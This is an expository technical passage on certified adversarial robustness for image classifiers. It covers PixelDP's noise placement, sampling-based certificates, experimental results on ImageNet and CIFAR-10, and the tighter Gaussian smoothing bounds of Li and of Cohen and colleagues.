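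The sensitivity of some standard layers is hard or impossible to bound. Batch normalization rescales the values inside a network using their average and spread over a batch of images, and Lecuyer and colleagues saw no good way to bound its sensitivity. They also removed a preprocessing step that standardized each image, because it made the sensitivity depend on the image. The step stretches a low-contrast image more than a high-contrast one, and stretches any perturbation along with it. Removing it also improved the accuracy of the undefended networks on all three datasets where they had used it. In transformers, a standard attention layer has no finite sensitivity if its inputs can be arbitrarily large, so Yan and colleagues added their noise before the first attention layer.

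Lecuyer and colleagues recommend adding the noise early, where the sensitivity is easy to bound, and relying on post-processing for the rest of the network. In all the configurations they list for their main experiments, the noise comes after the first convolution.

### Noise in a separate autoencoder

That first convolution can belong to a separate network instead of the classifier. An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its own input, often used to remove noise from images. Lecuyer and colleagues trained a small autoencoder with a noise layer and placed it in front of an existing classifier. The classifier receives only the autoencoder's output, and because post-processing preserves differential privacy, its scores are private too.

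Lecuyer and colleagues applied PixelDP to ImageNet this way, using Inception-v3, a large classifier that Google had already trained. The autoencoder's encoder had three convolutions, with the noise added after the first, and its decoder reused the same weights. After training the autoencoder, they froze it and trained Inception on the autoencoder's output for another 20,000 steps. They didn't have to retrain Inception from scratch or change its structure.

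Yan and colleagues later repeated the experiment with two classifiers behind the same type of autoencoder. At an attack bound of 0.1, Gaussian noise lowered Inception-v3's accuracy by 4.1 percentage points and a vision transformer's by 4.2. At 1.0, the drops were 27.0 and 29.3 points. The transformer was more accurate than Inception at every noise level, so a better classifier improves the result without any new privacy analysis.

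### Training with the noise in place

The certificate depends only on the noise at prediction time, so in theory one could train an ordinary network and add the noise afterwards. Lecuyer and colleagues tried this and got a certified accuracy close to zero. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) describes the same problem with pixel noise, where certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet falls sharply if the network was trained only on clean images. Such a network's answers vary a lot from one draw of noise to the next, so its top label rarely leads by enough to certify the prediction.

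PixelDP networks train with noise, using the usual loss function and optimizer. Each training image gets one random draw of noise per step, and the optimizer adjusts the weights to raise the correct label's score. Over many steps, this raises that label's expected score and lowers those of the other labels, which helps satisfy the robustness condition.

If the noise comes after a layer with learned weights, training can also shrink its effect. Suppose the optimizer multiplies the first layer's weights by 100 and divides the next layer's by 100. The network computes the same function as before, but the noise between the two layers has a hundredth of its former effect. Accuracy goes up, because the noise was making the task harder. But the first layer's sensitivity is also 100 times larger, and so is ε, which makes the certificate worthless.

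Lecuyer and colleagues prevent this by keeping the noise fixed and resetting the sensitivity of the layers before it after every training step. For the 1→1 and 1→2 norms, they rescale the columns of W. For the 2→2 norm they use a method from Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*. After each ordinary training step, this method applies the update

W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW

where β is a small positive number. The update changes each singular value s of W to (1 + β)s − βs³ and so moves it toward 1. With β = 0.1, a singular value of 1.2 becomes 1.15, and one of 0.8 becomes 0.83. Applying the update until all singular values equal 1 would be slow, so Cisse and colleagues apply it once per training step. Convolutions need a further correction because their windows overlap. In a one-dimensional convolution of width 3, each input value enters three windows, which can increase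 the 2-norm by a factor of √3, so the layer's output has to be divided by √3.

Cisse and colleagues constrained every layer of their networks and added no noise at prediction time. PixelDP constrains only the layers before the noise. A single update brings the singular values close to 1 but not exactly there, so it's safer to measure the sensitivity again before issuing any certificate. Yan and colleagues rescale the weights after every step, and their software rejects any network whose sensitivity isn't 1.

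### Earlier defenses with uncalibrated noise

Other researchers had tried randomness as a defense, but they had not worked out how much they needed. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked two such defenses. One scaled each image to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels and padded it with zeros to 331. The classifier kept an accuracy of 32.8% under the strongest attack the defense's designers tried. They considered it computationally impossible to attack all the random choices at once.

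Most attacks choose how to change the image by computing a gradient, which shows how the scores respond to small changes in each pixel. In a randomized network, the gradient differs from run to run, so an attack based on one run may change the image in a useless direction. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random draws, which reduced the resizing defense's accuracy to 0% without changing any pixel value by more than 0.031.

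The other defense, stochastic activation pruning, set randomly chosen values inside the network to zero. Athalye and colleagues also reported 0% for this defense, but according to *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (2020), their attack mostly failed against a correct implementation. Even after more than 10,000 steps, it produced the label the attacker wanted in fewer than half of all cases on CIFAR-10. Images designed to fool the same network without pruning succeeded in 70% of cases, so the pruning had mainly made the gradients less useful.

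Lecuyer and colleagues say both defenses are weak because they add too little noise and choose the amount without regard to sensitivity. They consider it unnecessary to add noise at every layer, as a third group had done, because the right amount at one layer is enough. Averaging over the noise doesn't defeat PixelDP, because its guarantee already applies to the expected scores.

Without such a guarantee, it's hard to tell whether a noisy defense works. Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of obscured gradients, and other researchers began to treat the list as a test. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) showed that a defense can pass this test even when its apparent robustness comes mainly from obscured gradients.

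### What became of the four placements

Adding noise to the pixels became the standard approach. Cohen and colleagues used it in 2019, and most work on randomized smoothing has followed them. It works with any network, and for Gaussian noise there is a much tighter bound than PixelDP's.

For Gaussian noise and 2-norm perturbations, adding the noise after a linear layer can't improve on adding it to the pixels. Let W be a linear layer with a sensitivity of at most 1, and let Z be Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, so that Wx + Z is the layer's output with noise added. Adding noise of standard deviation σ to the pixels x, applying W, and then adding Gaussian noise with covariance σ²(I − WWᵀ) gives exactly the same distribution as Wx + Z. Here I is the identity matrix. A network with noise after the layer is therefore equivalent to one with noise on the pixels and possibly some extra noise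 after the layer. If all singular values of W are 1 and it has no more outputs than inputs, as the Parseval method intends, there is no extra noise.

Any advantage must therefore come from something nonlinear before the noise. *SPLITZ* (Zhong and Tandon, 2024) applies a convolution and a clipped ReLU, then adds Gaussian noise. The clipped ReLU replaces negative values with 0 and values above 1 with 1. If an output of the convolution is well below 0 or well above 1, a small perturbation doesn't change the clipped value. The layers before the noise are therefore less sensitive near some images than you would expect from their weights alone.

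For example, suppose a layer multiplies three inputs by 2, 2 and 1, so that its sensitivity is 2. For the input (1, −1, 0) and changes of up to 0.1, the first output stays between 1.8 and 2.2 and always gets clipped to 1. The second stays between −2.2 and −1.8 and always gets clipped to 0. Only the third can change after clipping, so the sensitivity near this input is 1.

Let Δ_s(x) be the sensitivity of g within distance s of the image x, and let R_h be the certified radius of the second part of the network at g(x), measured in the space where the noise is added. The certified radius of the image is then

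R = max over s of min(R_h / Δ_s(x), s)

The minimum is necessary because Δ_s(x) only covers perturbations up to size s. If R_h is 0.6 and the sensitivity is 0.5 within a distance of 1.5, the certified radius is 1.2. During training, Zhong and Tandon add a penalty that lowers the local sensitivity, but only down to a threshold, because a layer whose output barely changes with its input loses accuracy.

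At a radius of 1.0 on CIFAR-10, their method has a certified accuracy of 43.2%. The best earlier method in their comparison reached 39.8% and ordinary smoothing reached 22.0%, both by adding noise to the pixels. On ImageNet the gain is small. At a radius of 2.0 they report 31.2% against 30.4%, and at 1.0 several earlier methods do better. They took the competing figures from other papers, so differences in training may account for some of the gap.

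In another of their experiments, on the MNIST handwritten digits, certified accuracy at a radius of 2.0 was 62.3% with the noise after the first layer, 51.0% after the second and 49.4% after the third. This supports the advice to add noise early. They also tried training the first convolution to have singular values close to 1, without the penalty on local sensitivity. On CIFAR-10 this did slightly better than ordinary smoothing at small radii and slightly worse at large ones, roughly as expected if a linear layer brings no advantage.

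Yan and colleagues also compared their repaired Laplace networks with networks that add noise to the pixels. Both types classified between 81% and 82% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. At a radius of 0.05, certified accuracy was 75.8% with noise on the pixels and 51.7% with noise after the patch embedding. The first figure uses the better bound for Gaussian noise and the second uses PixelDP's robustness condition, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of placement.

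Research on deeper layers has largely moved away from noise. If the sensitivity of the entire network is bounded tightly enough, a small change to the input can't change the scores much, so no noise is needed. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten years of this work, in which a bound on sensitivity is called a Lipschitz constant. The most common design gives every layer a constant of at most 1, so the product of these constants, which bounds the sensitivity of the whole network, is also at most 1 at any depth. For 2-norm perturbations, the certified radius is then the gap between the top two scores divided by √2. Computing it takes one run of the network and involves no sampling error. *LipNeXt* (2026) extends the approach to models with a billion parameters.

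The denoisers that many current defenses place in front of a classifier are successors to the autoencoder, but they receive images with noise already added to the pixels.

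## Certifying a prediction by sampling, and what PixelDP achieved

The robustness condition compares expected scores, which are averages over every possible draw of the noise. Nobody can compute these averages exactly for a large network because the layers after the noise are too complicated. Lecuyer and colleagues therefore estimate them from a few hundred noisy runs, work out how far off the estimates could be, and apply the condition to the least favorable values within that range.

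### From noisy runs to a certificate

To classify an image x, PixelDP runs the network n times with a fresh draw of noise each time and averages the scores of each label. The label with the highest average is the prediction. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded quantities, limits the error. With K labels, the following holds for all of them at once with probability at least η:

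|average score of label k − E(A_k(x))| ≤ √( ln(2K/(1 − η)) / (2n) )

The inequality requires only that the runs are independent and that every score lies between 0 and 1. For one label, the chance that the average is off by more than t in a given direction is at most e^(−2nt²). There are two directions and K labels, so the chance that any average is off by more than t is at most 2K·e^(−2nt²). Setting this bound equal to 1 − η and solving for t gives the formula.

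With ten labels, 300 runs and 95% confidence, the margin is √(ln 400 / 600), or about 0.10. If the average score is 0.85 for the top label and 0.05 for the runner-up, the top label's expected score is at least 0.75 and every other label's is at most 0.15. The number of labels has little effect on the margin because it is inside the logarithm. With ImageNet's 1,000 labels, the margin is 0.13.

PixelDP then checks the robustness condition with these bounds in place of the true values:

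lower bound for the top label > e^(2ε) · highest upper bound for a rival + (1 + e^ε)δ

If the inequality holds, the prediction is robust with probability at least η.

Repeating the run 300 times doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the average only has to be accurate, not private.

At 95% confidence, PixelDP may wrongly certify a vulnerable image in up to 5% of attempts. According to Lecuyer and colleagues, an attacker can increase this chance only by submitting the same image many times or taking control of the random number generator. Raising the confidence to 99.9% lowers the limit to 0.1% and, with ten labels, requires only about 65% more runs for the same margin.

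Wrong certificates also inflate measured certified accuracy, and Cohen and colleagues give a correction. On a large test set, a measured certified accuracy of 60% guarantees a true value of at least about 58% if each certificate can fail with probability 5%, and just under 60% if it can fail with probability 0.1%.

### The largest size that passes

So far the test gives a yes or no for one perturbation size. PixelDP also reports the largest size that passes, which is the certified radius R. R can differ from the attack bound the designer chose before training, because that choice only fixed the amount of noise. The same noise satisfies differential privacy for many combinations of r, ε and δ, and any combination that passes the test is a valid certificate.

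For Gaussian noise there is a closed form, which Cohen and colleagues derived in an appendix. Let p_A be the lower bound for the top label and p_B the highest upper bound for a rival. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the layers before it have a sensitivity of 1, solving the Gaussian recipe for δ gives

δ = 1.25 · exp(−σ²ε² / (2r²))

Inserting this into the robustness condition and solving for r shows that, for a given ε, every r below a certain limit passes. The certified radius is the highest such limit:

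R = max over ε of  σε / √( 2 ln( 1.25(1 + e^ε) / (p_A − e^(2ε) p_B) ) )

Here ε can be at most 1, because the Gaussian recipe isn't valid for larger values. It must also be below ½ ln(p_A/p_B), because otherwise p_A − e^(2ε) p_B is not positive and no δ can satisfy the condition.

In the example, p_A is 0.75 and p_B is 0.15. The certified radius is largest at ε ≈ 0.70 and δ ≈ 0.047, where it is about 0.27σ, or 0.07 for σ = 0.25. Fixing δ at 0.001 would reduce the radius to 0.21σ, and fixing it at 0.15 would reduce it to 0.22σ.

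Much of the potential radius is lost to sampling error. If the expected scores were known to be exactly 0.85 and 0.05, the radius would be 0.47σ. More runs recover most of the difference:

| Runs | Margin | Top label, at least | Runner-up, at most | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.03σ |
| 300 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.27σ |
| 3,000 | 0.03 | 0.82 | 0.08 | 0.40σ |
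| 30,000 | 0.01 | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.45σ |

Halving the margin takes four times as many runs, so the last few hundredths require many more. Even if the top label gets a score of 1 in every possible run, the formula gives at most 0.57σ, because ε can't exceed 1.

Laplace noise is simpler because δ is 0. The condition becomes p_A > e^(2ε) p_B, and since ε = r/λ at a sensitivity of 1, the certified radius is

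R = (λ/2) · ln(p_A/p_B)

in the 1-norm. This gives 0.80λ for the example. It has no ceiling, since the Laplace mechanism works for any ε.

Software can also search for the radius numerically. AIJack, an open-source library with its own version of PixelDP, tries 299 values of δ and repeatedly halves an interval to find the largest ε that passes. However, it doesn't reset the interval between values of δ, so it settles near the best ε for the first δ, 0.001. In the example it would return a radius of about 0.21σ, which is valid but smaller than necessary.

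### Averaged scores or single votes

In their main experiments, Lecuyer and colleagues averaged the network's scores. They also tried counting votes, where each run gives a score of 1 to its top label and 0 to all others. The lemma also covers these scores. On CIFAR-10, voting raised certified accuracy, but the network did slightly worse against actual attacks.

Replacing each run's scores with a single vote for the top label usually pushes the expected scores further apart. If the network gives the right label 0.6 and a rival 0.3 in every run, the averages are 0.6 and 0.3. At ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05 this fails the robustness condition, which requires the right label's average to be more than 0.95. With votes, the same network has expected scores of 1 and 0 and passes easily. But voting can also bring the scores closer together. Suppose the scores are 0.99 and 0.01 in 60% of runs, and 0.45 and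 0.55 in the other 40%. The average scores are 0.77 and 0.23, but with votes the expected scores are 0.6 and 0.4.

The other reason is statistical. A vote has only two possible values, so the number of votes for a label follows a binomial distribution, and a sharper bound is available than Hoeffding's. The usual choice is the Clopper-Pearson interval from 1934. If a label wins v of n votes, its lower bound is the smallest probability at which v or more wins would still have a chance above the permitted error. When all 300 votes go to one of ten labels, at the same 95% confidence as before, the two methods compare as follows:

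| Method | Top label, at least | Rivals, at most | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.39σ |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.54σ |

Hoeffding's inequality always gives an interval wide enough for the worst case, a score that is 0 half the time and 1 half the time. The Clopper-Pearson interval is narrower when one label wins almost every vote, because the votes then vary much less.

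Low variance can also reduce the margin for averaged scores. Lecuyer and colleagues mention the empirical Bernstein bound, whose margin depends on how much the scores vary in the sample. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, the margin for 300 runs and ten labels is about 0.07 instead of 0.10. About 0.05 of that margin depends only on the number of runs, so it remains even when the scores are constant.

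In *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Araujo and colleagues (2023) treat votes and ordinary scores as different temperature settings of the function that converts a network's raw outputs into scores. At a temperature close to zero, the scores become votes, with a large gap between the labels but a high variance whenever the top label changes from run to run. Higher temperatures reduce both the gap and the variance. Delattre and colleagues choose the conversion to balance the two and use the empirical Bernstein bound. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they certified more predictions than the best earlier methods they compared with, so the advantage of votes in the PixelDP experiments was not a general rule.

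A less sensitive network needs fewer runs, because under Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the variance of a score is at most σ²L², where L is the sensitivity of that score to changes in the image.

*Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) shows that the Clopper-Pearson interval is wider than necessary. A label can receive only n + 1 different counts from n votes, so the interval can't match the permitted error exactly for every probability. With 100 votes and a permitted error of 0.1%, it never rules out any probability above about 0.93. Adding one random number to the calculation makes the match exact, and Voráček proves that no other interval does better.

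### Accuracy and certified accuracy

Lecuyer and colleagues presented their final results at a security conference in 2019. They tested PixelDP on five datasets with three kinds of network. For ImageNet they used Inception-v3, which has 48 layers and 23 million parameters, behind the autoencoder with the noise layer. CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar small photographs in 100 classes) and SVHN each had a residual network with 28 layers and 36 million parameters. For MNIST a small network with three layers was enough. They trained separate networks for up to four attack bounds in the 2-norm, always with ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, and measured their accuracy on ordinary images:

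| Attack bound | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 77.5% | 95.5% | 78.6% | 96.3% | 99.2% |
| 0.03 | – | 93.3% | 73.4% | 96.1% | 99.1% |
| 0.1 | 68.3% | 87.0% | 62.4% | 93.1% | 99.1% |
| 0.3 | 57.7% | 70.9% | 44.3% | 79.6% | 98.2% |
| 1.0 | 37.7% | 44.3% | 22.1% | 28.2% | 11% |

The paper's text gives 37.7% accuracy for CIFAR-10 at a bound of 1.0, which is the ImageNet figure. At a bound of 0.1, accuracy falls by 9.2 percentage points on ImageNet and 8.5 on CIFAR-10. At 1.0, the noise has a standard deviation 2.5 times the range from black to white, and the MNIST network does barely better than guessing among ten digits.

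On ImageNet, the network built for a bound of 0.1 had a certified accuracy of 59% at a radius of 0.09, and the one built for 0.3 had 40% at 0.2. In their conference slides, Lecuyer and colleagues give more of the curve:

| ImageNet network | Accuracy | Certified at 0.05 | Certified at 0.1 | Certified at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built for 0.1 | 68% | 63% | 0% | 0% |
| Built for 0.3 | 58% | 53% | 49% | 40% |

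The first network certified most of its correct predictions for attacks up to 0.09 and none at 0.1. The paper's summary reports 60% for attacks up to 0.1, which slightly overstates the result.

Such curves end abruptly because a given amount of noise limits the certified radius. On CIFAR-10, the network built for 0.03 had the highest certified accuracy up to a radius of 0.03, the one built for 0.1 was best from there to 0.14, and the one built for 0.3 was best beyond that. The network built for 0.1 has a σ of 0.25, so its ceiling of 0.57σ is also about 0.14. Certifying predictions against larger perturbations requires more noise, which causes more mistakes on ordinary images.

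Against 1-norm perturbations, the best type of noise depended on the attack bound. At a bound of 0.1 on CIFAR-10, the network with Laplace noise had an accuracy of 90.5%, compared with 88.9% for the one with Gaussian noise, and it also certified more predictions. At a bound of 0.3, the Gaussian network's certified accuracy was consistently 1.5 percentage points higher.

These radii are small. With a 2-norm of at most 0.09, an attacker can change one pixel value by about 23 of the 255 brightness steps, or change 526 of the 268,203 values in an ImageNet image by one step each. At 0.2, the attacker can change about 2,600 values by one step each.

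### Accuracy under attack

Lecuyer and colleagues attacked 1,000 randomly chosen test images with Carlini and Wagner's method, one of the strongest at the time, to see how far PixelDP's robustness went beyond its certificates. They averaged the gradient over 20 draws of noise at each step to keep the randomness from misdirecting the attack. A second attack, averaging over 15 draws, was slightly less effective. They also confirmed that accuracy fell to zero for large enough perturbations, and that their attacks were more effective than both random changes and single-step versions.

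On ImageNet, perturbations of size 0.5 reduced the undefended network's accuracy from 77.5% to 11%, while the PixelDP network built for size 0.1 stayed above 60%. At size 1.5, the undefended network was always wrong, the network built for 0.1 was 30% accurate, and the one built for 0.3 was more than 39% accurate. These sizes are far beyond the certified radii, so the results apply only to the attacks tested. A stronger attack could lower these accuracies, whereas the certified accuracy of 59% at size 0.09 holds against any attack of that size, apart from sampling error.

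On CIFAR-10, Lecuyer and colleagues compared PixelDP with the adversarially trained network of Madry and colleagues. Without an attack, PixelDP was 87.0% accurate and Madry's network 87.3%. Under 2-norm attacks of size up to about 1.2, PixelDP was as accurate or slightly more so. This comparison favors PixelDP, because Madry's group had trained their network against ∞-norm attacks. PixelDP also provided certificates, and training it took much less computation. Adversarial training has to construct attacks at every step, whereas PixelDP's noise and sensitivity calculations increased the time per step from 0.65 to at most 0.66 seconds.

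PixelDP can also pass predictions it can't certify to a human instead of acting on them. This works even if the attacker has already altered the image. Suppose the system receives the altered image x + e and certifies its prediction with a radius larger than the size of e. The original image x lies within that radius, so the network would have given it the same label.

With a required radius of 0.05 on CIFAR-10, PixelDP answered for over 60% of the images, and 93.9% of those answers were correct. For attacks up to size 1.1, its answers were up to 10 percentage points more accurate than those of Madry's network. But PixelDP could skip hard images that Madry's network had to classify. A fairer test would also have let Madry's network drop its least confident predictions.

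The third comparison was with Wong and Kolter's certified defense, on the house numbers of SVHN. PixelDP was 93.1% accurate without an attack and 55% accurate under 2-norm attacks of size 0.5, compared with 79.6% and 17% for the other defense. Most of the advantage probably comes from PixelDP's much larger network. Wong and Kolter had also trained their network for the ∞-norm.

### Weakness in the ∞-norm

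When Lecuyer and colleagues switched to ∞-norm attacks, the order changed:

| Dataset | Attack size (∞-norm) | PixelDP | Other defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 69% | 77% (Madry) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.06 | 0% | 22% (Madry) |
| SVHN | 0.015 | 58.8% | 57.1% (Wong and Kolter) |
| SVHN | 0.03 | 22.8% | 32.7% (Wong and Kolter) |

PixelDP's larger network kept it ahead on SVHN for small perturbations only.

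The gap in certificates is much wider. On MNIST, Wong and Kolter certified 91.6% of the images against perturbations with an ∞-norm of up to 0.1, while PixelDP certified the same share up to a 2-norm of 0.19. A perturbation of a 784-pixel image can have a 2-norm up to 28 times its ∞-norm, so PixelDP guarantees only about 0.007 in the ∞-norm, roughly a fifteenth of Wong and Kolter's bound. Lecuyer and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and call for noise mechanisms designed for the ∞-norm.

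### The cost of many runs

PixelDP is slow at prediction time because it runs the network many times for each image. On CIFAR-10, one run took 0.01 seconds, 100 runs took 0.13 and 1,000 took 1.23. Lecuyer and colleagues found that certifying a prediction typically took about 300 runs, or 0.42 seconds, 42 times as long as a single run. The runs are independent, so they can be done in parallel, but this doesn't reduce the total computation.

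Finding the top label without certifying it takes fewer runs. About 25 sufficed in practice, and together they took three times as long as a single run. The label alone is enough when a system has to act on every prediction. Its developer can measure certified accuracy once on a test set and then compute only the label in daily use.

The number of runs depends heavily on the gap between the top two labels. By Hoeffding's inequality, telling them apart with probability η takes at most

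n = (2 / gap²) · ln(2K/(1 − η))

runs. For ten labels and 95% confidence, a gap of 0.8 requires 19. In their slides, Lecuyer and colleagues give the example of a gap of 0.1 at 99% confidence, which requires about 1,500.

Later work used more computation to certify predictions with greater certainty and at larger radii. According to Voráček, the standard is now 100,000 runs per image with a permitted error of 0.1%. Cohen and colleagues used these settings in 2019 and took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image.

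Many of these 100,000 runs are unnecessary, because ten may be enough to show that an image can't be certified at the desired radius. But one can't simply check the interval after every run and stop when it looks good, because each check is another chance of error. Voráček divides the permitted error α among the checks. The interval is updated only after 2, 4, 8, 16, ... runs, and the check after 2^k runs is allotted α/(k(k + 1)). These amounts add up to α, so the guarantee holds no matter when the procedure stops.

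*RRISE* (2026) lists other ways to reduce the number of runs, such as using fewer on easy images or reusing results from related classifiers, but notes that certification still relies on computationally intensive sampling for every input. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* replaces most runs of the network with a formula that approximates how the scores vary under noise. Sampling from that formula takes very little computation, but the certificate then also depends on the approximation's accuracy.

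## Why the privacy bound was loose and what replaced it

Gaussian noise has some chance, usually tiny, of turning an image into any other image. A network that gives the same label in every possible noisy run must therefore give that label to practically every image, so no perturbation can change the smoothed prediction. The true radius in this case is infinite, but PixelDP's formula gives 0.57σ. Within about a year of PixelDP, two groups derived larger radii from the same noise and the same two probabilities, p_A for the most likely label and p_B for the runner-up. The second group found the largest radius that can be proved from these two probabilities alone.

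### Where the radius gets lost

The ceiling of 0.57σ comes from the restriction to ε ≤ 1. With p_A = 1 and p_B = 0, the PixelDP radius for a given ε is

σε / √( 2 ln( 1.25(1 + e^ε) ) )

Even if the classifier gives the same answer under every noise sample, the largest radius PixelDP can certify grows with ε only up to 0.57σ, at the limit of ε = 1. Certifying a radius of 0.5 therefore requires a σ of at least 0.88, almost the whole range from black to white. Dropping the limit on ε would make some certificates false. The classical formula lets the noise shrink in proportion to 1/ε, but for a small δ, Gaussian noise needs a standard deviation of more than about r/√(2ε) to cover a radius r, and this shrinks more slowly.

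Below the ceiling, the recipe still overstates δ. At PixelDP's usual settings, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, it gives σ = 2.54r. Comparing the two noise distributions directly shows that this much noise achieves ε = 1 with a δ of about 0.0011, more than 40 times smaller. The constant 1.25 comes from a convenient upper bound on the Gaussian's tails, which guarantees enough noise but usually far more than necessary.

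Setting ε = 0 shows how much certified radius the recipe loses. The exact δ is then the total variation distance, 2Φ(r/(2σ)) − 1, and the top label only has to lead by more than 2δ. If p_A is 0.8 and p_B is 0.2, the lead of 0.6 is enough as long as δ is below 0.3, which is true for every r up to 0.77σ. For the same probabilities, the recipe certifies 0.235σ with its best choice of ε. Most of the loss in this example therefore comes from the recipe rather than the definition of differential privacy.

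The rest of the looseness comes from using a single pair (ε, δ). For a given amount of Gaussian noise, every ε has its own smallest δ, and these pairs form a curve. PixelDP chooses one pair and uses it both to limit how far the top label's score can fall and to limit how far the rival's can rise. The two limits are generally sharpest at different pairs, so the combined condition is too pessimistic. When the scores are 0.8 and 0.2, the radius is still close to the best possible value of 0.84σ. When they are 0.99 and 0.01, the gap is large. Exact values of δ raise the radius from 0.555σ to 1.32σ, but the best possible radius is 2.33σ.

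Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, therefore treat the values on this curve, called hockey-stick divergences, as the ones that characterize tight certificates. Later privacy theory recovers the best possible radius from the whole curve.

### A bound from the Rényi divergence

*Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2018) made the first improvement by replacing the pair (ε, δ) with the Rényi divergence, the measure of difference between distributions that Pinot and colleagues also used. The method adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the pixels and counts the classifier's votes for each label. A perturbation of size r can change the distribution of labels by a Rényi divergence of at most αr²/(2σ²), where α is the order of the divergence.

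Li and colleagues then worked out how much the distribution of labels must change before a different label wins. Among all distributions in which the original top label no longer wins, they looked for the one closest to the original. It gives the top two labels equal probabilities and leaves the other labels in their old proportions. Its divergence from the original distribution is

−ln( 1 − p_A − p_B + 2·M )

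where M is a kind of average of p_A and p_B:

M = ( ½ (p_A^(1−α) + p_B^(1−α)) )^(1/(1−α))

As long as αr²/(2σ²) is smaller than this divergence, the label can't change. Solving for r and choosing the best order gives the certified radius:

R = max over α > 1 of  σ · √( −(2/α) · ln( 1 − p_A − p_B + 2·M ) )

(The appendix in which Cohen and colleagues reproduce this formula misprints the outer exponent of M as 1 − α.)

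For probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the best order α is about 1.5. M is then 0.356, so the winner can change only if the divergence is at least −ln(0.711), or 0.341. A perturbation of size r produces a divergence of 0.75·r²/σ², which stays below 0.341 up to r = 0.674σ, almost three times PixelDP's radius. The formula also sets no upper limit on the radius, because α can take any value above 1.

Li and colleagues also added a term to the training loss that penalizes the network for giving different scores to an image and its noisy copy, a technique called stability training. Against perturbations with a 2-norm of up to 36 brightness steps (0.14 on the scale from 0 to 1), they certified 65.6% of CIFAR-10 images, with an ordinary accuracy of 80.5%. The strongest earlier certified defense, a cascade of several networks, certified 58.7%, with an ordinary accuracy of 68.8%. On MNIST, at a radius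 of 1.58, the cascade certified more images (74.6% against 69.0%) but had lower ordinary accuracy (81.4% against 98.9%).

### The worst classifier that fits the probabilities

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues found the best possible bound for Gaussian noise on the pixels. The base classifier f is any function that assigns a label to an image, and the smoothed classifier returns the label that f is most likely to give to x + Z, where Z is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. They proved that no perturbation with a 2-norm below

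R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

can change the smoothed classifier's label. Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.8) is 0.84 and Φ⁻¹(0.2) is −0.84.

The proof identifies the base classifier most vulnerable to a given perturbation e. Let S be the set of noisy images to which f gives the top label. Noise centered on x lands in S with probability p_A. Noise centered on the perturbed image, x + e, lands in S with a probability that depends on the shape of S. Nobody knows that shape for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues asked how small the second probability could be for any set with the same p_A.

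The worst set contains a share p_A of the noise around x and as little as possible of the noise around x + e. It consists of the images z where the probability density around x + e is lowest relative to the density around x, added in order of this ratio until they make up that share. Any other set with the same share of the noise around x must replace some of these images with ones that have a higher ratio, so it can't contain less of the noise around x + e.

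This is the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933. In their problem, a statistician sees one observation and has to decide which of two distributions it came from, with a fixed limit on one type of error. The best test compares the same ratio with a threshold. In the robustness proof, the base classifier's decision takes the place of the test.

For Gaussian noise, the ratio at z is

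exp( e·(z − x)/σ² − ‖e‖²/(2σ²) )

where e·(z − x) is the dot product. The ratio depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of e. The worst set is therefore a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to e. This reduces a problem with hundreds of thousands of dimensions to one dimension. Along the direction of e, the noise is an ordinary normal variable with standard deviation σ, so the boundary must lie a distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) beyond x to enclose a share p_A of the noise. The perturbed image is closer to the boundary by r, the length of e. The top label's probability can therefore fall no lower than

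Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ )

By the same argument, the runner-up's probability can rise no higher than

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ )

The lower bound on the top label's probability exceeds the upper bound on the rival's exactly when the perturbation size r is smaller than R. If the two probabilities start at 80% and 20%, then after a perturbation of size 0.5σ the top label's is at least 63% and the rival's is at most 37%. At 0.84σ, both bounds reach 50%.

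The argument assumes nothing about the base classifier. *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (Scholten, Schuchardt et al., 2023) calls the Neyman-Pearson lemma the foundation of such certificates. The lemma also applies to other noise distributions, although the worst set is then not always a half-space.

### A second proof

*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) gave a shorter proof a few months later, and another group published the same result that year. Let h be any function of the image with values between 0 and 1, and let ĥ(x) be its average under Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The quantity Φ⁻¹(ĥ(x)) then changes by at most r/σ when x moves by r.

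To see why, take σ = 1 and suppose that ĥ(x) = p. As x moves in some direction, ĥ changes at a rate equal to the average of the product of h(x + Z) and the noise's component in that direction. Among all choices of h with average p, this rate is highest when h equals 1 where the component is largest and 0 elsewhere, which again describes a half-space. The highest rate is the normal density at Φ⁻¹(p). Applying Φ⁻¹ divides the rate by this density, so Φ⁻¹(ĥ) changes at a rate of at most 1.

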